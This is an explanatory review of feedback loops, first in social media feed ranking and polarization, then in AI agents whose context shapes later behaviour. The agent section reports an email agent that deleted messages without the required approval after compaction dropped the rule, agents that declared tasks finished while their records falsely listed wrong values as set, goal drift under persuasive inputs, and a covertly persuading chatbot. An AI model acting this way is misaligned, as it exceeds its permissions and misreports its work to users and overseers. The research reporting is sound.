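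The rankings all began in random order, so these differences developed only through earlier visitors' behavior. The experiment is therefore direct evidence of a loop through a crowd. But the click-only rankings also formed a loop, which worked in the opposite direction by moving centrist articles up to an average position of 2.4, compared with 5.5 in a random order. Part of the 20% gap may come from that moderating loop, so the increase over a ranking that never changed would probably be smaller than 20%. There would still be some increase, because the personalized ranking for right-leaning readers put extreme-right articles at 3.2 on average.

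D'Ignazi and colleagues had also simulated the site, using the behavior they measured with random lists. Across the eight combinations of topic and rule, the correlation between simulated and observed results was 0.88, both for extremeness and for the gap between the sides. For the full distribution of clicks, it was 0.97. This is a better test than most recommender simulations have had, because the researchers measured people's responses instead of assuming them. A high correlation shows that the simulation gets the pattern right, but not necessarily the size of each effect.

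In the simulation, extremeness rose at first and then leveled off after 200 to 300 visits. With the rule that used likes and personalization, the mix of clicks settled at a more extreme level but did not keep becoming more extreme. The simulation fixed the mix of articles and did not let readers' opinions change between visits, so it leaves out two ways a real platform might continue to drift.

The reward for likes was also very large, with one click followed by a like counting as much as 101 ordinary clicks. The experiment changed this reward and the personalization together, but in simulations each increased extremeness on its own, and personalization had the stronger effect on the gap between the sides. The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because people who used the same ranking influenced one another. The results held when the researchers grouped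 neighboring clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three rankings per combination were too few to compare whole rankings.

### Angry replies

X's ranking formula counts replies, including angry ones, so the recommender can treat anger as interest. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) studied the feeds of 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The researchers then compared the values in the posts with each participant's own values.

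Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. It also reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein says more narrowly that the conflict showed up in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate influence on the ranking. The pattern was stronger among Democrats.

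The study measured conflicting values, and people can disagree with a post without getting angry, although press coverage called the posts "ragebait". An earlier audit of the same platform, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), measured anger. Tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those in a chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75, and readers reported feeling angrier by 0.37. They also placed less value on the political tweets the algorithm selected than on those in the chronological feed.

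It is less clear that hostility itself attracts engagement. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not receive more engagement than moderate ones. Perhaps the algorithm responds more to particular reactions, such as replies, than to engagement overall.

Epstein and colleagues write that engagement-maximizing algorithms create "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment", but their observational data don't establish this. In a runaway loop, the mismatch between a person's values and their feed would grow as they kept replying. A mismatch could also have a simpler cause. In an essay published by Stuff, the researchers report that X's algorithm most favored posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. If X promoted such posts to everyone,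 people who care more about other values would see a mismatch even if they never replied. Epstein told 404 Media that a larger supply of right-wing posts might explain the difference between the parties. Researchers could distinguish a feedback loop from uniform promotion by asking a random half of users to stop replying and checking whether their feeds changed.

The most direct support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study by confirming that angry replies had caused people to see more such content. Bier said that the company had recently given predicted replies 15 times more weight on posts by friends, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is an executive's account, not a published experiment. If he is right, X greatly weakened the link from angry replies back to exposure by changing how it weighted one predicted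 action, presumably without any change in its users' tempers.

### How ranking may change what people write

Ranking also affects the people who post, because they can see which of their posts spread. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November, that researchers have paid too little attention to this. Clementson describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people learn from those rewards what to post, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Ranking can then seriously harm the whole platform even when results about short-term persuasion are mixed.

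Suppose a candidate for city council writes one post about bus routes and another that mocks an opponent. The algorithm shows the mocking post to 50 times as many people, so the candidate writes more like it. Followers with chronological feeds see those posts too. An experiment that compares chronological and algorithmic feeds therefore misses this part of the algorithm's influence, because both groups read authors who have adapted to it. The experiment could find no difference between the groups even if ranking had made the entire platform more hostile.

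This is a good reason not to treat null results as evidence that ranking is harmless, but it doesn't show that the effect on authors is large. Munger, a political scientist, had earlier made the stronger claim that audience feedback to people who produce content is "by far the largest effect". That claim is based on a model of supply and demand on social media, not a measured comparison with the effects on readers.

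Existing feed experiments provide little evidence on whether the reach of people's hostile posts affects what they write later. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how many posts and replies their participants wrote, but they did not analyze the content. They also changed what participants read, not how many people saw what they wrote. A platform could test the effect of reach by randomly selecting some authors, showing their hostile posts to fewer people, and tracking what they write over the next few months.

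Researchers could also compare what people posted before and after a platform-wide change, such as the one Bier described, though elections and other news would complicate the comparison. People might also be slow to change what they post. Someone who gained 10,000 followers by mocking opponents would still have those followers after the ranking changed, and might keep posting the mockery they came for.

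## How large the effects are and why estimates differ

Researchers have studied readers much more than authors, but even the results for readers seem to conflict. Switching X's algorithm on changed people's political opinions, while switching Facebook's off had no detectable effect on them. Seeing fewer hostile posts on X for a week made people feel warmer toward the other party, but seeing fewer like-minded posts on Facebook for three months did not. Some of this conflict disappears when the estimates are in comparable units and shown with their precision.

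### Units, compliance and precision

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations because their surveys use different scales. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, and a shift of 0.03 would move them to about the 51st.

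Most of these figures are intention-to-treat estimates, which compare everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they complied. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about 85% of participants said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed. Leaving out the other 15% would spoil the random assignment, because people who follow instructions may differ from people who don't. Including them dilutes the estimated effect. If a new feed moved opinions by 0.14 standard deviations among the 85% and by nothing among the rest, the estimate would be 0.12. Gauthier and colleagues found very similar effects when they adjusted for compliance, so dilution matters little in their experiment.

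A null result rules out only effects large enough that the experiment would probably have detected them, so a smaller effect may still exist. Researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it. A true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to pass that test four times out of five. Since a 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is about 0.7 times the width of its interval.

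| Experiment | Change | Duration | Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) | Reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Affective polarization | Below 0.03 SD | Probably near 0.02 SD |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3 months | Affective polarization | At most 0.03 SD either way | 0.019 SD |
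| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and news | 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.12 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.05 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and news | 0.02 SD (−0.03 to 0.06) | 0.06 SD |
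| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | 7 days | Warmth toward the other party | 2.11 points (0.15 to 4.06) | 2.8 points |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts on X | 7 days | Warmth toward the other party | −2.48 points (−4.79 to −0.17) | 3.3 points |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three platforms | Fall 2024 to early 2025 | Affective polarization | −0.027 SD | At most 0.04 SD |
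| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video recommendations | One session | Policy opinion, from 0 to 1 | 0.03 among conservatives in one of three experiments | About 0.04 |

The last column uses the figure that Nyhan and colleagues published for their study. The entry for Guess and colleagues assumes similar precision, because the samples were about the same size. The last two entries are inferred from the estimates being significant, and the others come from the widths of the intervals.

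Both of Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are smaller than the effects their trials could reliably detect, so the estimates are probably exaggerated. If removing hostile posts made people's feelings 1 point warmer, the first trial would have had about a one-in-six chance of producing a significant result, and only an estimate of nearly 2 points or more would have been significant. Although they used pilot studies to choose their sample sizes, and the opposite results of the two trials are evidence against chance alone, the true effects may be well below 2 points.

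But precision alone doesn't explain the difference from Facebook. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an effect of 2.11 points would be about 0.1 standard deviations, five times the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could detect. Removing a third of like-minded posts for three months clearly changed people's feelings by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

### What "three years" compares

Piccardi and colleagues compare their results with the growth of partisan animosity in the United States. They equate 2.11 points with 3 years of national change and 2.48 points with 3.6 years, which implies that Americans' ratings of the other party have been falling by about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the confidence interval for the first trial runs from less than three months of change to almost six years.

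The comparison matches a difference between two groups, measured one day after a week-long treatment, with a lasting change in the national average. One afternoon can be a degree warmer than the previous one, a difference equal to several decades of global warming, without the climate having changed by that much. To show that a week of better ranking had lastingly undone three years of polarization, the researchers would have needed to survey people again months later.

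"Three years" also sounds large because the national trend is slow. The effect is only about 2% of the 100-point thermometer. If every week added another 2.11 points and none of it faded, the total after a year would be 110 points, which is more than the scale allows. Either part of each week's effect fades or later weeks have less effect than the first.

### What a weekly push of 2 points could become

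Suppose hostile posts shift a person's feelings by 2 points every week, and a share ρ of the accumulated change survives each week. The total change then levels off at 2 / (1 − ρ), and a person who has used X for years would already have reached that level. If a treatment removed the posts, the first week without them would undo 2 points of the change, whatever the value of ρ.

| Weekly retention ρ | Share of one push left after a month | Total after a year | Eventual total |
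|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 0.8 | 38% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 63% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.96 | 84% | 44 points | 50 points |
| 0.99 | 96% | 81 points | 200 points |

A week-long experiment can't distinguish between these rows, so two people could agree completely about the 2 points even if one thinks feeds barely matter and the other thinks they have transformed politics.

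The best measurements of retention come from a different kind of persuasion, conversations with an AI that argues for a political position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. If the effect fades at a constant rate, weekly retention is about 0.8. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer follow-up. The AI's effect on people's agreement with British policy proposals fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 after a median of ten months, so about 14% remained. At a constant rate, weekly retention is about 0.96.

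These figures give eventual totals of about 10 and 45 points for the same weekly push. Both are probably wrong, because opinions don't seem to fade at a constant rate. Much of the effect disappears within weeks, and the rest fades slowly. An experimenter who extrapolates from a one-month check would therefore underestimate how much can build up.

The part of the effect that fades slowly is also hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's lasting effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or from 3% to 26% of the original effect. The effect of human persuaders, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. A policy opinion formed in a conversation may also fade more slowly or more quickly than irritation at the opposing political party after a week of scrolling.

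For feeds themselves, the closest we have to a measurement is the rough estimate from X that at least three quarters of the shift lasted seven weeks. That would mean a weekly retention of at least 0.96, though this figure reflects both memory and continued exposure to followed accounts.

A total of 45 points is implausible. National ratings have been falling by less than a point a year, and many partisans already rate the other side so low that their ratings can't fall much further. The formula also assumes that the hundredth week of insults has as much effect as the first, but people may get used to them.

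The null results on Facebook leave a smaller version of the same gap. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, argues that the data from Meta's 2020 experiments are too noisy to detect small effects that could compound, a point he credits to a review by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people between about six and thirteen weeks into the treatment. Suppose the true effect on affective polarization after ten weeks was 0.019 standard deviations, the smallest they could reliably detect. It would hardly grow after that if weekly retention were 0.8, but would eventually reach about 0.06 if retention were 0.96 and 0.2 if it were 0.99. The experiment is therefore compatible with a substantial long-run effect only if very little of the effect fades each week.

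### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) directly tested whether subtle influence adds up, using 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

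Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand people, which is probably too few to distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero.

The result is evidence against the idea that weak influence becomes strong simply by continuing for a couple of months. It is less informative about whether opinion changes last, because there was very little change to accumulate. If nothing faded, the chatbot pushed opinions by about 0.004 standard deviations a week. If a fifth of the accumulated change faded every week, the weekly push was about 0.008. Under either assumption, a single open conversation had more than 40 times the effect of a week of covert arguments.

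The covert chatbot also could argue about the policy only when the subject came up. People who never mentioned the policy got no arguments about it, but they still count in an intention-to-treat comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 in a typical unrestricted conversation. A chatbot that only occasionally slips in an argument presumably makes far fewer. Hostile posts on X appear without anyone raising the subject, and they usually flatter the reader's side instead of arguing against it, so a feed might have a larger effect than the chatbot did.

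Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from AI, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The same problem affects experiments that require people to watch political videos. The 21 points would also shrink to about 3 after ten months if they faded as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study did.

### Who and what the estimates cover

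A large sample gives a precise estimate of the average effect, but estimates for small groups within it are much less precise. An estimate for 5% of a sample has a standard error about 4.5 times as large as one for the whole. Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations in their full sample, but for a group of that size the minimum would be about 0.09. Their subgroup tests can also identify only groups defined by something the researchers measured, such as ideology or digital literacy. If one Facebook user in a thousand were highly susceptible for some other reason, that would be about 230,000 of the site's monthly American users but fewer than 25 people in the experiment.

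The estimates also leave out effects that reach both the treatment and control groups, such as authors adapting to the ranking. Messing points out that Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups, which helps determine which posts are available to rank, but research on feed ranking takes those connections as given.

Differences in platform and year may explain much of the apparent conflict between the Facebook and X results. Politics made up only about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, but half of the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X in 2023. If effects were proportional to the amount of politics, the effect of 0.12 standard deviations they measured on X would shrink to about 0.017 on Facebook, which even Meta's experiments would probably have missed. This calculation is rough because the teams classified political posts differently and the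 0.12 figure is for policy opinions. The X experiment, like the Facebook ones, detected no effect on affective polarization, and its confidence interval excludes effects much above 0.04 standard deviations.

Estimates also differ because researchers measure polarization differently. According to Messing, the 2018 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook used a polarization index that included how much news they saw from their own side. Seeing such news is normally considered a possible cause of polarization, and the effect is no longer significant when the index excludes it. Experiments on leaving Facebook and on changing its feed may therefore disagree less than they seem to, which weakens one of the arguments that followed accounts sustain the algorithm's influence.

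### Counting by article or by site

In one dispute, researchers drew different conclusions from the same data depending on what they counted. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in another study from Meta's 2020 project, measured ideological segregation in the political news that Facebook users saw. Their index is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same sources and 1 if they have none in common. They calculated it first for the links people could have seen from their friends, pages and groups, and then for the links the algorithm placed in their feeds. They concluded that segregation was higher for the second set, which would mean that ranking builds filter bubbles. Science put the research on its cover with the words "Wired to Split".

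Messing, who used to work at Facebook and had co-written an earlier study of the same question there, objected in a letter to the journal. The increase appears when each website counts as one source, but ranking makes no difference on average when each article counts separately.

A change to the feed can raise segregation measured by site without changing segregation measured by article. Suppose that half of the links people could see go to YouTube, where conservatives watch only conservative videos and liberals only liberal ones. The other half go to partisan news sites that only one side reads. Segregation is 1 by article but only 0.5 by site, because both groups use YouTube. Now suppose that the algorithm demotes YouTube links for some unrelated reason, such as slow loading, until they make up a fifth of the feed. Segregation by site rises to 0.8, but segregation by article stays at 1,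 because neither group was watching the other's videos before the change.

Messing suggests this kind of explanation but doesn't prove it. The case for counting articles is still strong, and González-Bailón and colleagues warn that counting sites understates segregation, perhaps substantially. Messing also cites the supplementary results of Guess and colleagues, in which Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

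Although the average was zero, segregation rose slightly after ranking for articles shared by friends and pages, and fell for articles shared in groups. Counting by article makes the overall division look much larger. Liberals and conservatives on Facebook were reading very different articles, and that difference already existed in what their friends, pages and groups had posted, before the feed algorithm ranked the posts.

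## How an agent's running context changes its behaviour

Feedback is much easier to test in agents than in people, at least within a single run, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers can rewrite an agent's entire context and see what it does next, which they can't do with a Facebook user's past.

### Planted errors in a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier mistakes. Each step of the task is almost trivial. The context contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives one word and adds its number to a running total. If the total is 40 and "apple" stands for −12, the correct answer is 28.

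All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first. A small, constant error rate could explain that, since a model that is right 95% of the time gets 14 turns in a row right only 49% of the time. But accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. An early mistake carried forward can't explain this drop, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

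Models may become less accurate in long contexts because of the length itself or because earlier errors cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with made-up ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, so length alone hardly hurt them. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, in both large and small models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next words, because a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

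The experiment measures the function g from the urn model directly. Here x is the share of wrong answers in the history, and g(x) is the chance that the next answer is wrong. Self-conditioning means that g rises with x, but the errors may still settle at a low level. Suppose that a model errs 2% of the time after a flawless history and 42% of the time after a history of nothing but errors, with a straight line in between:

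g(x) = 0.02 + 0.4x

The fixed point is about 0.033, so feedback raises the error rate from 2% to 3.3% and no further. A straight line can't have a slope above 1, because a probability can't rise by more than 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. For errors to keep growing, g would need to be steep over some middle range of x, and researchers would have to plant errors at many different rates to find that range.

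Sinha and colleagues also read annotated transcripts of agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figure was 33% for a simulated web shop and 48% for household tasks described in text. They did not test these causes with an experiment. An agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its own mistake, or it may be unable to come up with an alternative.

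### What reasoning and forgetting can fix

When the researchers let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The reasoning text did not refer to those answers, which may be why they did not lower accuracy. Another possible reason is that developers train such models by rewarding correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue patterns in the context.

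Telling models to check their earlier work was less reliable. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled their contexts and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

A sliding window, which deletes all but the most recent turns, worked better. The smaller the window, the longer the model kept going, because old errors were deleted before they could influence many later answers. This method worked here because the model needs only the last total and the next word for this task. If an agent booking a holiday kept only its last five steps, it might lose the record of the budget as well as its mistakes.

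### Failed drafts and newer models

Reasoning gives less protection when the earlier mistake was made on the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

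| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and a single wrong draft made almost no difference to them on the previous year's problems. The smaller open-weight models often lost a third or more. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not eliminate the loss. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the new attempts were also structured like the failed one, so the models were borrowing its approach as well as its answer.

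The two experiments probably got different results for reasoning because their tasks differed. In the running-total task, a model can ignore its old answers and add up the numbers again, but Cheng and colleagues' instructions made the models study the failed draft.

More errors in the context lower performance further, at least in some models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports drops in performance of 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake and 24% to 62% after five. The researchers picked the mistakes at random from multiple-choice options, which means many were answers the model would have been unlikely to give on its own. Models also became more confident after reading an earlier answer, whether or not it was right.

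Long contexts may also weaken reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that they led models to reason more briefly and check their work less often. An added instruction to check everything again closed part of the gap. A model that resists planted errors in a short test may therefore be less resistant to them late in a long run.

All these experiments plant errors and measure the next answer. Cheng and colleagues also tested a loop in which GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, then repeatedly read its own solution and wrote a new one. Accuracy gradually declined, whereas taking a majority vote among independent attempts by the same model steadily improved it.

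Such a loop can decline only if the model also spoils correct drafts. Suppose GPT-OSS-20B starts with 52% of its answers correct and repairs 19% of wrong drafts, roughly its figures in the table. If it keeps a share a of its correct drafts correct, its accuracy in the next round is

0.52a + 0.48 × 0.19

This is below 52% only if the model spoils more than about 18% of its correct drafts. If it spoiled 30%, accuracy would fall for several rounds and then level off near 39%. The calculation wrongly assumes that all problems are equally hard, but it suggests that an agent rereading its own work can get worse for a while before its accuracy stabilises.

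### When a clean history is false

If errors in the context cause more errors, a developer might want to edit them out. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested such edits with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 319 tasks in which an agent was filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and had already entered a wrong value. They froze each task at that point, edited the history in different ways, and had one of the two models continue. They then measured the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the one with the error, that ended up correct.

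A truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The score fell from 50% with the original history to 44%. Both the truthful note and the rewritten history put the correct value in the context, but the rewritten history also made it look as if nothing was left to fix.

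The comparison is imperfect because the note came as a message from the user, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own action. The models were also continuing another model's work. But the mismatch also occurs in ordinary runs. In 393 of the 1,074 source runs that an agent declared finished, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully set.

A visible error can therefore mislead an agent or show it what to repair. Pakhomov and colleagues' note also gave the right answer, unlike the warnings that failed to help in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A sliding window would have removed the error from the agent's view but left it in the grid.

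### Choosing what to read

In those experiments, the researchers chose what the model read, whereas the battery agent searched for pages itself, as many deployed agents do. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared assigned reading with research the model did on its own.

The researchers first asked six models to support or oppose statements on 51 political questions, such as gun control and abortion. The models then studied one of 14 political or historical figures and their publications. Half of the figures were conservative and half were progressive. In the reading condition, the model received up to 80,000 words of text, while in the research condition it gathered its own material from the web. It then answered the same questions again. The researchers call the answers "stated beliefs", without claiming to know what happens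 inside the model. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a political position, and called those choices behaviour.

| Model | Answers changed after reading | Answers changed after research | Behaviour changed after reading | Behaviour changed after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
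| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Every model changed fewer answers after research than after reading, and GPT-5 changed hardly any. The difference was smaller for behaviour. Averaged over the six models, research changed 8% of answers and 15% of behaviour, while reading changed 15% and 17%. The behaviour results therefore give little support to the idea that models resist influence better when they choose their own sources. Someone who monitored GPT-5 by asking for its opinions would have seen almost no effect of its research, although about a tenth of its choices had changed. Some of those changes may be random, and researchers could estimate how many by testing a model twice with nothing to read in between.

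The conditions also differed in much more than who chose the text. The research agents mostly kept short excerpts and summaries, which Geng and colleagues attribute to copyright restrictions, while the readers had long, continuous texts. The effect of conservative texts grew as the researchers lengthened them from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A web search may also return several points of view, whereas a political book usually argues for one.

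Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In a smaller test with three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the full texts, and in 77% after reading only the ten sentences most relevant to each question. Removing the 200 most relevant sentences from the full texts left the figure at 90%. Apparently, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text could change Grok 4's position. DeepSeek-V3.1's positions changed far less in every version of the test, so this may be peculiar to Grok 4.

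An agent's choice of pages can affect its later behaviour only through the context. A second copy of the model given exactly the same context, including the record of searches, would behave the same way apart from randomness. A fair test would therefore compare the pages an agent picks with pages drawn at random from the same search results, at equal length and in the same format. The agent might pick pages that support its view, or it might look for opposing ones.

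Geng and colleagues also stopped after one round. To find a loop like the battery agent's, they would have had to let each model search again and check whether its new position led it to different pages. If GPT-5 still searches the same way after changing a tenth of its choices, there is no self-reinforcing loop.

### Repeated summaries

An agent can condense a full context into a summary, a step developers call compaction. On a long task, the agent later summarizes text that already includes its earlier summary, so a distortion could pass from one summary to the next.

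Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, illustrate the danger with an invented example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. The first summary describes the user as liking spicy food, a later one as loving very spicy food, and the agent ends up suggesting wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chili. Lam and colleagues also argue that distortion can grow in proportion to the number of summaries, but they assume that every summary adds some error and that the errors never cancel out.

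*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measures a simpler failure, the loss of instructions. Agents on long tasks had three rules to follow. On average, the summary was missing about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The summaries kept information that the agent could have reread from its disk, but dropped some rules that it couldn't reread.

The losses slowed considerably after the first compaction. If every compaction had dropped a third of the remaining rules, almost none would have survived ten of them, but about one in three did. Falling from two rules in three to one in three over the next nine compactions implies a loss of only about 7% each time. Perhaps some rules are easier to lose than others, or a rule that makes it into the first summary is easier to copy into the next. Extrapolating from the first compaction alone would greatly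 overestimate the long-run damage.

A lost rule can do serious harm even if the process never speeds up. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that was sorting a user's email and needed approval before deleting anything. The summary of its context left out the approval requirement and described the job as deleting promotional messages and spam. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without asking. The agent was following its context correctly, so checking whether it was still doing its task would have found nothing wrong.

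In real coding sessions where users had set such conditions, at most 28.6% of the conditions survived compaction. The researchers then built a tool that stores conditions separately from the summary. In three controlled scenarios, it preserved more than 90% of them, and agents complied with 93% to 96%. The tool keeps the most important sentences from being distorted by summarization, but it doesn't make the summaries more accurate.

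Both studies measure whether a condition survives, not whether a mild preference grows stronger. To test the spicy food example, researchers could start with preferences of known strength, summarize them repeatedly, and have people rate how strong each version sounds. The average rating should rise if summaries exaggerate preferences, whereas some ratings should rise and others fall if the summaries are only inaccurate.

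### Conversations that settle

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift in long conversations usually levels off. The researchers had three open-weight models play customers who were shopping or booking flights. In another task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while new instructions pushed them to break the rules. At every turn, the researchers compared the model's next-word probabilities with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1. The difference, D, is zero when the predictions are identical.

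The difference, D, fluctuated without climbing steadily. Reminding the models of their goal on turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered the average D by 6% to 12%. With the reminders, another model's average rating of how well the responses fitted the customer's goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. This is evidence that drift doesn't have to get worse with every turn, and that a simple reminder can help.

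The evidence for a force that pulls models back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

change in D = a + b × D

and found that b was negative, meaning that D tended to fall after a high value and rise after a low one. But dice do this too. After a six, the next roll is usually lower, although nothing pulls it down. If each turn's D were a fresh random draw, b would be about −1, and the fitted values without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The gain of the loop is 1 + b, so the first two are almost exactly zero. A deviation on one turn then has practically no effect on the next, which is reassuring but isn't the same as recovery.

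The fitted b of −2.44 for the smallest model with reminders can't be taken at face value, because it implies a gain of −1.44 and swings that grow on every turn. Eight turns are probably too few to estimate such an equation. GPT-4.1 also read the same conversation as the model under test, so D would not have risen if the conversation had pulled both models in the same direction.

A conversation can also settle a long way from where it started. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. Debates between copies moved toward a stable region that depended more on the model than on the topic, and mixed debates usually ended somewhere between the two models' regions. This resembles the urn with a biased coin, where the share settles reliably at 0.9. An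 agent that rereads mostly its own writing might settle into its model's habits, whatever its task.

### Goals under pressure

An agent's goal matters more than its style. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave them the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then read news articles and emails in favour of the other goal, none of which contained an order to switch. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that went to stocks suited to the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

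When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in all four models. With this added instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Once an agent had drifted, the simulation also began to send it news that praised its new direction, so part of the feedback came from the simulated world, as it might for a real fund manager.

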